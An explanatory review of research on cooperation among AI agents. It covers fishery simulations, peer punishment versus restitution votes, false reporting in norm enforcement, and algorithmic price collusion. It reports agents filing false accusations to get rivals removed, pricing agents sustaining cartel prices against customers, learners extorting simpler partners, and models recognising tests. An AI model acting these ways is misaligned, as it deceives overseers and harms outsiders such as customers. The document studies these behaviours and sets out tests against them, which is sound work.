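*CoopEval* ran each match-up only three times, and Tewolde and colleagues accept that results for individual combinations may not be statistically significant. They rely on averages over many match-ups, which is reasonable for the large gap between contracts and reputation but less safe for mechanisms with closer averages. The average for repetition has a standard error of 0.14, mainly because results varied so much between the four games, so a different set of games could easily put repetition above mediators.

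The experiment also tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. Tewolde calls the ranking a starting point and says other versions might change it. Reputation has the most room to improve, since agents had to work out its norms for themselves.

All six models are now old. The newer models in the follow-up also defected almost every time in a single round without a mechanism, which suggests that this baseline still holds. Nobody has repeated the full comparison with the newer models, so the ranking may have changed.

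A broader objection is that researchers can learn little about advanced agents from such games, however often they repeat them. Cecilia Elena Tilli's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives four reasons. First, the games are too simple to generalise from, while realistic ones make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Second, models react to irrelevant details of wording and have probably seen the classic games in training. Third, models that are bad at pursuing goals may cooperate out of incompetence, which could give false reassurance. Fourth, models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

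The two experiments support some of these reasons more than others. Wording clearly matters, since Claude stopped cooperating altogether when Kundu and colleagues described agents as a certain percentage "different" instead of "similar", and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. A model can also recognize the game behind neutral labels. Gemini 3 Flash called one of the unnamed games in *CoopEval* "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" in its reasoning. Neither experiment can show whether a model that has learned the textbook answer would act the same way with a customer's money.

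Incompetence could explain why GPT-4o cooperated, but not why the other models did. They found the dominant move without help, and the reason they gave most often for cooperating under the mechanisms was that it maximised their own payoff. If that was why they cooperated, stronger models have the same reason to cooperate.

Failures in simple games may also be more informative than successes. An agent that cannot use a three-round record in the cap game will probably not do better with a long and ambiguous record in a real market, but one that signs a good contract in the cap game may still sign a bad forty-page contract.

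Tilli proposes measuring specific properties of agents instead, such as whether they keep commitments that disadvantage them, how they discount the future, whether they punish those who wrong others and how easily others can exploit them. Researchers would then study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact. Tilli accepts that simulated games can still test predictions about these effects, and that the infrastructure around the agents also matters.

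An agent that breaks promises when it would gain by doing so needs a contract with a deposit. A reputation system is useless if agents ignore how their partners have treated others. An operator can test for both tendencies in its own tasks, choose a mechanism based on the results, and then run the agents together to see whether they behave as predicted.

Tewolde proposes recording such results on a "mechanism card", based on the model cards that AI companies publish. It would list the mechanism's requirements and theoretical guarantees, the version tested, and how it performed and failed. A card for *CoopEval*'s contracts would have to include that the average was high, that weaker models did badly in the stag hunt, and that one model may have ended up worse off than if everyone had defected.

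## Protecting a shared resource when language-model agents can sanction each other

The largest groups in *CoopEval* had three agents, and the platform carried out their contracts. Agents that draw on a larger shared pool, such as a fixed budget of computing time, may have to restrain each other. People often do this by paying to punish free riders, with mixed results. Language models have so far done worse than people with such punishment, and better with votes that undo the damage.

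### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in the same lake. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and talk with each other. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

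The agents can catch 10 tons each every month, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If one agent takes an extra ton, the lake is 2 tons short the next month, and the group must catch 2 tons less to refill it, or 0.4 tons less per agent if they share the reduction equally. The greedy agent gains a net 0.6 tons, while the group loses a net 1 ton. When the lake has room for the fish to double, leaving a ton in it is like contributing to a public goods game with r = 2 and n = 5, except that the return comes a month later.

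The models of 2024 mostly failed to sustain the shared resource. GPT-4o did best, keeping it alive for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios about a pasture and a polluted river. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 7 runs, and most models in none. Agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource 22% more than agents that could. The resource lasted four months longer on average when Piatti and colleagues reminded the models what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. But the reminder also stated that amount, so it may have helped because the models no longer had to calculate it.

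GovSim's agents could criticise each other but could not impose penalties. To test whether talking was enough, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents share the resource for three months, then added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs with the newcomer, compared with 8 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the average agent's total catch also fell, from 66 tons to 35. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

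Newer models do not reliably solve the problem either. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent also needs 7 tons of fish a month to stay in the game. When fish were plentiful and agents had no power to make rules, the group lasted 12 months without any agent starving in 52.5% of runs.

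### Agents that choose whether to have sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the choice that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had given people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally.

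Every agent had another 20 tokens, which agents in the group with sanctions could use to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The agents could not talk, and the researchers reshuffled their labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation or keep retaliating against the same agent. The prompts gave the agents no goal.

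If nobody punishes, the average payoff is 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, whichever groups the agents join. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so any shortfall from that figure is due to punishment. The last column of the table gives this no-punishment payoff for each model, based on its average contribution.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Average payoff | Payoff without punishment |
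|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 | 45.5 |
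| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 | 43.2 |

Contributions rose or stayed high among the first four models, which do not reason at length before answering. The o1 and o3-mini models, which do, did worse in three ways. Contributions by o1-mini fell to nothing as its agents left the group that had sanctions. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini consistently contributed about half its tokens. At high effort, it swung between cooperating and defecting, as did o1-preview.

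Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. The reasons agents gave for how much they contributed fit this conclusion. Agents in the cooperative groups appealed to cooperation in 92% of their explanations, while o1-mini did so in 28% and mentioned free riding just as often.

The evidence that reasoning itself is the cause is weaker. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they also differed from the other models in other ways. When o3-mini reasoned more, its agents contributed more but had lower payoffs, because they lost more to punishment. At high effort, they ended up with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. That result comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview.

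Llama contributed as much as the people in the original experiment, who averaged 18.3 tokens. Those people used punishment more often than rewards, by 1.66 to 1, but every model used rewards more often. GPT-4o almost never punished and earned the most, although it contributed 5 tokens fewer than Llama.

The models' contributions also barely changed when the researchers varied how many tokens each punishment point took. An agent that keeps all its tokens in a group of seven contributors gains 15.4, so the others need 6 punishment points to cancel the gain if each point takes 3 tokens, and 16 if each takes only 1. Yet Llama contributed 18.7 tokens in the first case and 18.8 in the second, and o1-mini contributed 5.4 and 6.1. Each variation was run only once, but the results suggest that neither model was calculating how many tokens it would lose to punishment. The strength of punishment had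 no clear effect on people's welfare in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment either.

### Punishment that lowers contributions

The agents in that experiment chose their own groups, so those that chose sanctions may have been ones that would have cooperated anyway. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) instead tested the same models with and without punishment. Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and the standard four-player game from Herrmann and colleagues' experiments.

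The last column of the table shows how many more punishment points an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means the agents punished high contributors more than low contributors.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra points per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
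| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. Without punishment, people's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens per round, and the threat of punishment stops this decline. The models' contributions rose slightly without punishment, so there was less for it to prevent. This partly explains why the gain from punishment was smaller than among people, but it doesn't explain why the models' contributions fell with punishment.

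The three models' punishment of high contributors is a more direct explanation. Each additional token an agent contributed drew 0.62 punishment points, and each point took away 3 tokens. The agent therefore lost almost 2 tokens to punishment, on top of the 0.6 it lost by contributing.

Some groups of people also punish cooperators, but largely out of revenge. Teo found almost no correlation (−0.13 to 0.12) between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors from the first round, before there was anything to avenge. The 7-billion-parameter model first punished low contributors and only later began punishing high ones, so Teo's description of the habit as a reflex fits it less well. Even so, rules against feuding would not help agents like these, because they are not punishing out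 of revenge.

The 32-billion model punished the right agents but still gained nothing. To help, punishment must also change what the punished agent does next, and Teo argues that these models do not adjust in this way. In *level-k* theory, a level-0 player ignores strategy, and a player at any higher level responds to players one level below. Teo thinks a model recognises the type of game, picks a level that fits it and stays there. For instance, the 32-billion model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but almost never contributed less when Teo told it that the current round was the last.

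Teo treats the findings about who gets punished as provisional, because they changed with the size of the model and the wording of the prompt. The program that processed the agents' answers also counted any it could not parse as zero punishment. The drop in contributions is more consistent. Teo tested four of the models with the penalty called a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points, and contributions were higher than without a penalty in only one of the 16 combinations. But the wording could matter more than the penalty itself. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens when the prompt said "punishment" and 5.9 when it said "points".

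Other model families show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested small open models in the same kind of game. The option to punish lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by more than half of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change in two models that never punished.

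### Returning the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) tests a different kind of sanction in a fishing game. A single greedy outsider emptied the fishery within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents. The researchers then let the agents vote on sanctions, and if a majority agreed, the offender's catch went straight back into the lake. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight runs per setting. These gains are relative to a very poor baseline, so an operator should also look at how many fish are left.

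Returning the catch immediately worked better than returning it later or ejecting the outsider, perhaps because under GovSim's rules the stock regrows from the fish that remain. If the outsider takes 40 of 100 tons and the other four take 10 each, only 20 tons remain, and they double to 40.

- If the 40 tons go back at once, 60 tons remain and the lake refills to 100. The next month starts as if nothing had happened.
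- If the group ejects the outsider and it keeps its catch, the next month starts with 40 tons. The remaining four must cut their catch from 10 tons to 5 each just to stop the lake from shrinking. If they carry on as before, they empty it themselves.
- If the fish come back a month late, they miss a round of breeding. The four must again cut back in the meantime, or the fishery will have collapsed before the fish return.

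Ejection and delay both depend on the cooperative agents noticing the shortage and adjusting quickly, which many models do badly. Immediate restitution requires them only to vote. It can also work on an outsider that ignores incentives, because the outsider doesn't have to learn from the penalty.

Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking alone. *Restitution Over Deterrence* interprets the contrast with the other models as a sign that formal enforcement works because it does not rely on social responsiveness. This is plausible, but persuasion also requires an outsider that can change its behavior in response to what it is told. An operator whose agents are good at persuasion would still need restitution against an outsider that runs a fixed program.

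Restitution also deters a selfish agent if votes succeed often enough. If an agent takes 40 tons instead of the 10 it would get by complying, and loses the whole catch whenever the vote passes, then overfishing yields less on average only if the vote passes more than 75% of the time. Below that rate, overfishing yields more on average, even though each successful vote still repairs the damage. Mistaken votes do fairly little harm. If the group wrongly returns a compliant agent's 10 tons, the agent loses its catch for the month, but the fish are still in the lake and will multiply if there is room.

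### False accusations and failed votes

The vote protects the lake only while most voters are honest and competent. In a group of five, if each agent independently has a 10% chance of being greedy, greedy agents will be in the majority less than 1% of the time, but if the chance is 30%, this rises to 16%. Copies of one model are not independent, though. If a prompt or an update makes one copy vote badly, it will probably do the same to the rest, so a majority vote among copies may be little safer than a single judge.

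Dishonest agents can also use sanctions against their competitors. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, ran simulations in which half the agents were badly behaved and any agent could report another for breaking the rules. At first, any agent that was reported was removed immediately. Some of the bad agents had learned only from examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to reporting. In simulated markets for advertising and chatbots, they still filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

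In a fishery based on GovSim, the same agents mostly filed accurate reports, probably because stopping others from overfishing was in their own interest. But agents that the researchers had told to win at all costs filed false reports that removed most of the group within three rounds.

Checking each report with a small language model before acting on it improved results in 11 of 12 settings and made no difference in the other. Removing any agent whose report failed the check worked very well against agents that lied constantly. But it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake, and in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random.

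Ye and Steinhardt's most reliable system gave each reporter a reliability score, and the score determined how much weight a report carried. A new agent starts at 0.67, which is just enough to trigger a check. An agent with v confirmed reports and f false ones has a score of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how heavily false reports count. With k = 3, one false report lowers a new agent's score to 0.33 and a second lowers it to 0.17, while a confirmed report raises it only to 0.75. An agent can therefore make an honest mistake and recover, but it cannot keep lying and restore its score with an occasional true report. This system came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings.

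Honest agents may also fail to pass a sanction that the group needs. Rehm let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, this raised the share of runs in which the group survived without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed everyone, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

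The agents often proposed exiling a named member, but only 1.6% of those proposals passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches. In a separate test of one removal law, agents approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the member who would be removed, and 55% when the removal would take effect only in some later crisis. The members facing removal had done nothing wrong, so agents may be more willing to remove one who cheats. But a group may leave a power unused even when its survival depends on using it.

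### How the results fit together

Peer punishment works only if agents give up some of their own payoff to punish, target free riders and change their behaviour when punished. The models tested so far have failed at different steps. GPT-4o rarely punished, the middle-sized Qwen models punished contributors, and the largest Qwen model punished free riders but without effect. Restitution requires only that a majority recognise who has overfished, because the platform then carries out the restitution.

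This agrees with *CoopEval*, where models did better with binding contracts than with records they had to interpret. Models also seem to favour central penalties when they design the rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs. They proposed only penalties that the simulation or an overseer would apply, and never suggested that members pay to punish each other.

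These results are hard to compare because the experiments on peer punishment used small or old models, while *Restitution Over Deterrence* included much newer ones. Today's strongest models might punish more sensibly than Qwen 2.5 did. Until someone tests both kinds of sanction with the same models in the same game, the main argument for restitution is that it requires little of the agents.

### Checks before relying on sanctions among agents

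1. See whether the platform can simply refuse withdrawals above a limit. This needs no accusations or votes, but someone must know the right limit and revise it when conditions change.
2. Run the group without sanctions, first with compliant agents and then with one greedy outsider. If talking is enough to restrain several different outsiders, including one that follows a fixed program, sanctions may be unnecessary.
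3. Add the sanctions and, as in a trial with people, compare payoffs after all costs and record who punishes whom. If agents punish high contributors from the first round, revenge is not the cause, so take the power to punish away from them.
4. Penalise an agent directly and see what it does in the next round. If nothing changes, use sanctions that repair the damage instead of ones that are supposed to teach a lesson.
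5. Repeat the trial with different names for the penalty and with the options in a different order. In Bin Tareaf's tests, swapping two options lowered one model's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.
6. Stage an obvious violation many times and record how often the vote passes and how long it takes. Then accuse a compliant agent and record how often the group sanctions it anyway.
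7. Include agents that file false reports, and test a group in which several agents share the same fault. Check reports before acting on them, and give less weight to reporters who have been wrong.
8. Reduce the resource partway through the trial. Rules that work when there is enough for everyone may fail when there is not, and a reserve can help. When Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 tons to distribute, survival without starvation under scarcity rose from 2.5% to 27.5% of runs, almost always without exiling anyone.

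## Checking that cooperation among trained agents does not harm outsiders

A high rate of cooperation doesn't show whether people outside the game gain or lose. Agents that keep a lake full of fish also help anyone who fishes there later, while two sellers that keep their prices high help only themselves and make their customers pay more. Both groups may use the same kind of reciprocity.

### When cooperation is a cartel

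Suppose two online sellers, A and B, offer the same item, which costs them $5. Every week, each seller chooses a price of $10 or $8. A hundred customers then buy one item each from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The table gives the weekly profits in dollars, with A's first.

| | B charges $10 | B charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $10** | 250, 250 | 0, 300 |
| **A charges $8** | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

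This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging $10. Under grim trigger, a seller who undercuts the other gains 50 once and loses 100 in every later week, so the sellers can sustain the high price if δ is at least 1/3. Most sellers who expect to stay in business have a δ far above that.

At the high price, the sellers together earn $200 more and their customers pay $200 more. Welfare as measured so far rises by $200, because it counts only the participants, who are the sellers. The customers' loss can also exceed the sellers' gain. If ten of the customers would pay at most $9, they buy nothing at $10. The sellers then gain only $150, while the customers lose $190.

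Researchers who study cooperation can easily overlook harm to outsiders. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, Tewolde and colleagues gave the top score to two sellers who both named the highest price.

### How Q-learners can reach cooperation

Sellers' agents may settle on the high price without being told to. In a one-shot dilemma, reinforcement learning trains an agent to defect, since defecting always earns more. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the outcome depends on how the agents learn.

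A simple method is *Q-learning*. The agent keeps a table of estimates of each action's payoff in each situation, including payoffs from later rounds. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes experiments, and after each round it updates the estimate for the action it took.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two Q-learners can move from constant defection to win-stay lose-shift. Suppose the two sellers use the same table, remember only last week's prices and have a δ of 0.9. After a week in which both charged $8, the value in the table is 2,000 for charging $8 again and 1,800 for raising the price to $10.

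1. Both charge $8 and earn 150 per week, which is worth 150/(1 − 0.9) = 1,500 in total. The estimate of 2,000 falls towards 1,500, and once it drops below 1,800, both raise their prices.
2. After a week at $10, both return to $8, because the table still gives undercutting a higher value than staying at $10. They alternate between the two prices, and the estimate for undercutting falls towards 1,974.
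3. If the table values staying at $10 at 2,200, both stay there once the estimate for undercutting drops below that.

A and B now have an effective punishment for undercutting. If A undercuts B, A gains 50, but both charge $8 the next week, which costs A 100. This deters A if δ is above 1/2. In general, δ must exceed (T − R)/(R − P). That bound is 1 in the cap game, so the proof does not apply there.

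The proof also needs favourable starting estimates, small learning steps and few experiments. When the learners experiment, it shows only that they will probably reach either win-stay lose-shift or the alternating pattern of step 2. The most restrictive condition is the shared table, which makes both sellers raise their prices in the same week. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which learners with separate tables also cooperated most of the time, but they have not proved that result.

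### Learning to influence a partner's learning

Most learning methods treat the partner's strategy as fixed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that agents trained independently in this way kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Their agent predicts how its partner will change after one more step of learning, and how its own strategy affects that change. It then adjusts its strategy to do well against the updated partner. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that two such agents learned to play tit for tat.

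The cap game shows why this helps. Suppose Rose cooperates with probability *a* after Bill has cooperated and with probability *b* after he has defected. Cooperating lowers Bill's payoff by 1 now and raises his expected payoff in the next round by 2(*a* − *b*), so in a long game he learns to cooperate if *a* − *b* exceeds 1/2. If Rose ignores the effect on his learning, she has no reason to reward him.

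But once she takes it into account, she has a reason to reward him as little as possible, a strategy game theorists call *extortion*. With *a* at 0.55 and *b* at 0, Bill still does better by cooperating, but he averages only 1.1 per round while Rose averages 2.45.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that extortion can turn into cooperation when both sides attempt it. The agents trained on 100-round games, half against another learning agent and half against a partner with a random fixed strategy, and had to work out which kind of partner they faced. They learned to adapt to their partner during a game, which made them vulnerable to extortion. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

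Agents that met only other learners, or that knew from the start whom they faced, ended up defecting, so variety among partners seems to matter more than any special learning method. Weis and colleagues point out that language models also train on varied material and adapt to the text they are given. If the result carries over to language models, developers could unintentionally train models that reciprocate with each other and form cartels.

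An agent that cooperates with its copies may still exploit others. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer search for a learning rule that earned as much as possible over a long series of games. Two agents with the resulting rule both cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds. Against a simple learner, an agent with this rule ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%.

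The cooperation between copies is weaker evidence of learned reciprocity than it looks. In training games between copies, Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of the two payoffs, so neither could gain by exploiting the other. The agents had no such incentive to avoid exploiting the simple learner.

### Comparing algorithms with people

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared how Q-learners and people play the same repeated games. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48. For each combination of R and δ, they trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms that remembered one round. Training stopped once neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds at the latest. The data on people came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants.

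| δ | R = 32: algorithms / people | R = 40: algorithms / people | R = 48: algorithms / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0.4% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.9 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. At δ = 0.75 and R = 40, the algorithms almost never cooperated, even though δ was above the 0.67 that Bertrand and colleagues' proof requires with these payoffs. They did not meet the proof's other conditions, because each had its own table and they experimented heavily at first.

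The result also depends on how the programmer sets up the learning. With about fifty times as much experimentation, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people when δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48. But when δ was 0.9 and R was 40, the extra experimentation cut the algorithms' cooperation from 39% to about 20%.

People mostly cooperated through tit for tat and grim trigger, as in earlier experiments. Many algorithms instead used win-stay lose-shift or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call *win-shift lose-shift*. Win-shift lose-shift cooperates only after both players have defected, so two algorithms that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as the sellers do in step 2 above. It was the most common strategy when R was 48 and δ was at least 0.9, although it is easy to exploit.

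When the researchers instead regrouped ten algorithms into new pairs after each game, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Two sellers that face each other for years are therefore more of a concern than traders that keep changing partners.

### Evidence from pricing

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes *algorithmic collusion* as independent pricing algorithms learning to keep prices above the competitive level. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learners could do this in a simulated market. When one algorithm cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually rose again, as they would if the other algorithm had punished the cut.

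Bertrand and colleagues also describe evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations, where pricing tools based on machine learning spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted the tools. If the tools had merely helped each station predict demand, one would expect a station that was the only one to adopt them to benefit too.

Many learning algorithms do eventually lower their prices to competitive levels. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven kinds of algorithm in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. But pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 rounds to get there. If they changed prices every hour, that would take 68 years, so customers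 could pay high prices for a long time even if the algorithms eventually compete.

Language models adapt faster. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues examined in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) whether models that set prices would reach high prices without being told to collude. Bichler and colleagues report that they can, and found the same in the harder case where both sellers offer identical goods.

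How a seller deploys the model greatly affects prices. Models that chose a price every round, after reading a raw record of both sellers' recent prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Other models chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds, based on a summary of past results, and moved towards competitive prices. These set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature was decisive. In some markets that mixed set-ups, one model set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, with both prices still above cost.

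Differences between sellers can also protect customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. In the example above, a seller with a δ of 0.3 would undercut even a very patient rival.

### Retaliation or a failure to learn

Economists disagree about whether high prices among learning algorithms come from retaliation. An algorithm without memory cannot respond to its rival's past prices, but two such algorithms may still keep prices high. Suppose both sellers once charged $8 and earned 150, and now charge $10 and earn 250. Each algorithm still estimates that charging $8 earns 150. Either could now earn 300 by undercutting the other at $8, but the high price lasts because neither has tried $8 again and learned this.

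Several results support this explanation for simple algorithms. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) derives a formula for whether algorithms without memory will cooperate, given the payoffs and the learning rate. Kasberger and colleagues describe research by Asker and colleagues in which prices quickly became competitive once the algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged.

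It cannot be the whole explanation, because algorithms with memory can learn strategies that punish undercutting. In Bertrand and colleagues' proof, the learners end up punishing undercutting enough to make it unprofitable. The algorithms that learned win-shift lose-shift fall between the two explanations, because they respond to past moves but not in a way that makes exploitation unprofitable.

An investigator can test this by forcing one seller to charge $8 for a week and then letting both algorithms continue. A price cut by the rival may be ordinary competition, but retaliation is more likely if the cut lasts long enough to cancel the first seller's gain and both prices then return to $10. If the rival doesn't react, and the first seller keeps charging $8 because it has found that this earns more, the high price probably resulted from a failure to learn.

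Customers suffer the same harm whether the algorithms have failed to learn or are retaliating against undercutting, but the remedy differs. Better feedback may be enough for algorithms that have failed to learn, but it could help retaliating algorithms detect undercutting.

### Leaving cooperation to an AI agent

People may also use AI agents to shift the burden of cooperation onto others. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) models a population in which AI agents replace some of the players. The remaining players stand for people, and higher-earning strategies spread among them over thousands of generations. Hintze and Adami compare three policies.

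- **Agents must always contribute.** Total contributions rise with the number of agents, but people contribute no more than before.
- **People control the agents around them.** They make the agents contribute and keep their own money.
- **Agents copy the person they play with.** People begin to contribute at much lower values of r.

The second result arises because an agent bears the loss from its own contribution, while the person who controls it shares in the return. In the public goods game with n = 3 and r = 1.5, that person gains 0.5 from the agent's contribution but would lose 0.5 by making their own. In Hintze and Adami's example, a driver programs an AI-driven car to give way when he joins the road. He loses nothing by this, but any passengers in that car would lose time. Deducting agents' contributions from the payoffs of the people who control them would end this exploitation, but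 those people would then have no reason to let the agents contribute either.

Copying works because a person who contributes also brings in contributions from the agents. If a share ρ of the other players are agents that copy, contributing pays when

r ≥ n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)).

With n = 3 and r = 1.5, half of the others must be such agents. The Brighter Side of News reports in *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* that the model assumes these agents copy perfectly, and that the researchers caution against applying it directly to real settings.

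Copying can also make a cartel more secure. If B's agent instantly matches A's price, A earns 150 by charging $8 and 250 by charging $10. A then has no reason to cut its price, even for a single week.

### What an outsider can inspect

Enforcement usually leaves written evidence. If a contract fines sellers for charging less than $10, a regulator who obtains the contract can see its purpose and order the platform to stop enforcing it. Even if the contract is secret or describes the fine as a penalty for "disruptive pricing", there is still a rule and someone who applies it.

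If the threat of retaliation is enough to sustain reciprocity, nobody carries it out, and the sales records show only two steady prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors must look beyond an agent's prompt and underlying model, because the way a seller deploys the agent also affects prices.

Even examining the agent's current strategy may not be enough. When Lee and colleagues gave their agent its final strategy from the start and stopped it from learning, its partner, the simple learner, cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds instead of 92.9%. The agent had obtained its partner's cooperation through the way it changed its strategy over time, which an outsider who examined only the final strategy would have missed.

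Some simple agents are easier to inspect. When algorithms remembered only one round, Kasberger and colleagues could read each algorithm's strategy directly from its table. For longer memories, the researchers forced one algorithm to deviate and inferred the other's strategy from its responses. Auditors of language models will usually have to use this second method, so they need permission to run the agents as well as read about them.

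### Testing for harm to third parties

A designer should first list all the outsiders the agents' choices affect and add their gains and losses to those of the participants. With the ten customers who will pay at most $9, the high price raises the sellers' profits by 150 but lowers the total by 40. If outsiders benefit, as they may when firms cooperate to reduce pollution, the same calculation shows that the cooperation is worth protecting.

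The tester also needs to know what outsiders would get if the agents competed. In the example, the competitive price is $8 and the cartel price is $10, so an average price of $9.50 means the sellers have achieved 75% of the possible increase. This resembles the scores researchers use for cooperation, except that a higher score is worse for the customers. The average should cover the whole trial, including the time before prices settle.

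The tester should first run each agent against copies of itself, since identical agents are equally patient and may coordinate more easily. The tester should then add other models, simple learners and an impatient seller. Harm that appears only between copies may still matter if most sellers buy the same agent. The tester should also vary how often the agents set prices and whether they can see their rivals' past prices, and repeat the forced price cut in each version.

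A tester who checks only prices can miss some kinds of harm. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulated firms, run by language models, that divided a market between them without communicating directly. It also describes platforms and sellers that independently learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The tester should therefore also record who sells to whom, and compare what the shopping agents bought with the best offers available to them.

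If the agents pass in simulation, the operator can give them to one seller in some markets and to several sellers in others. If margins rise only where competitors both use the agents, as they did at the German petrol stations, the operator should withdraw the agents from those markets and repeat the tests.
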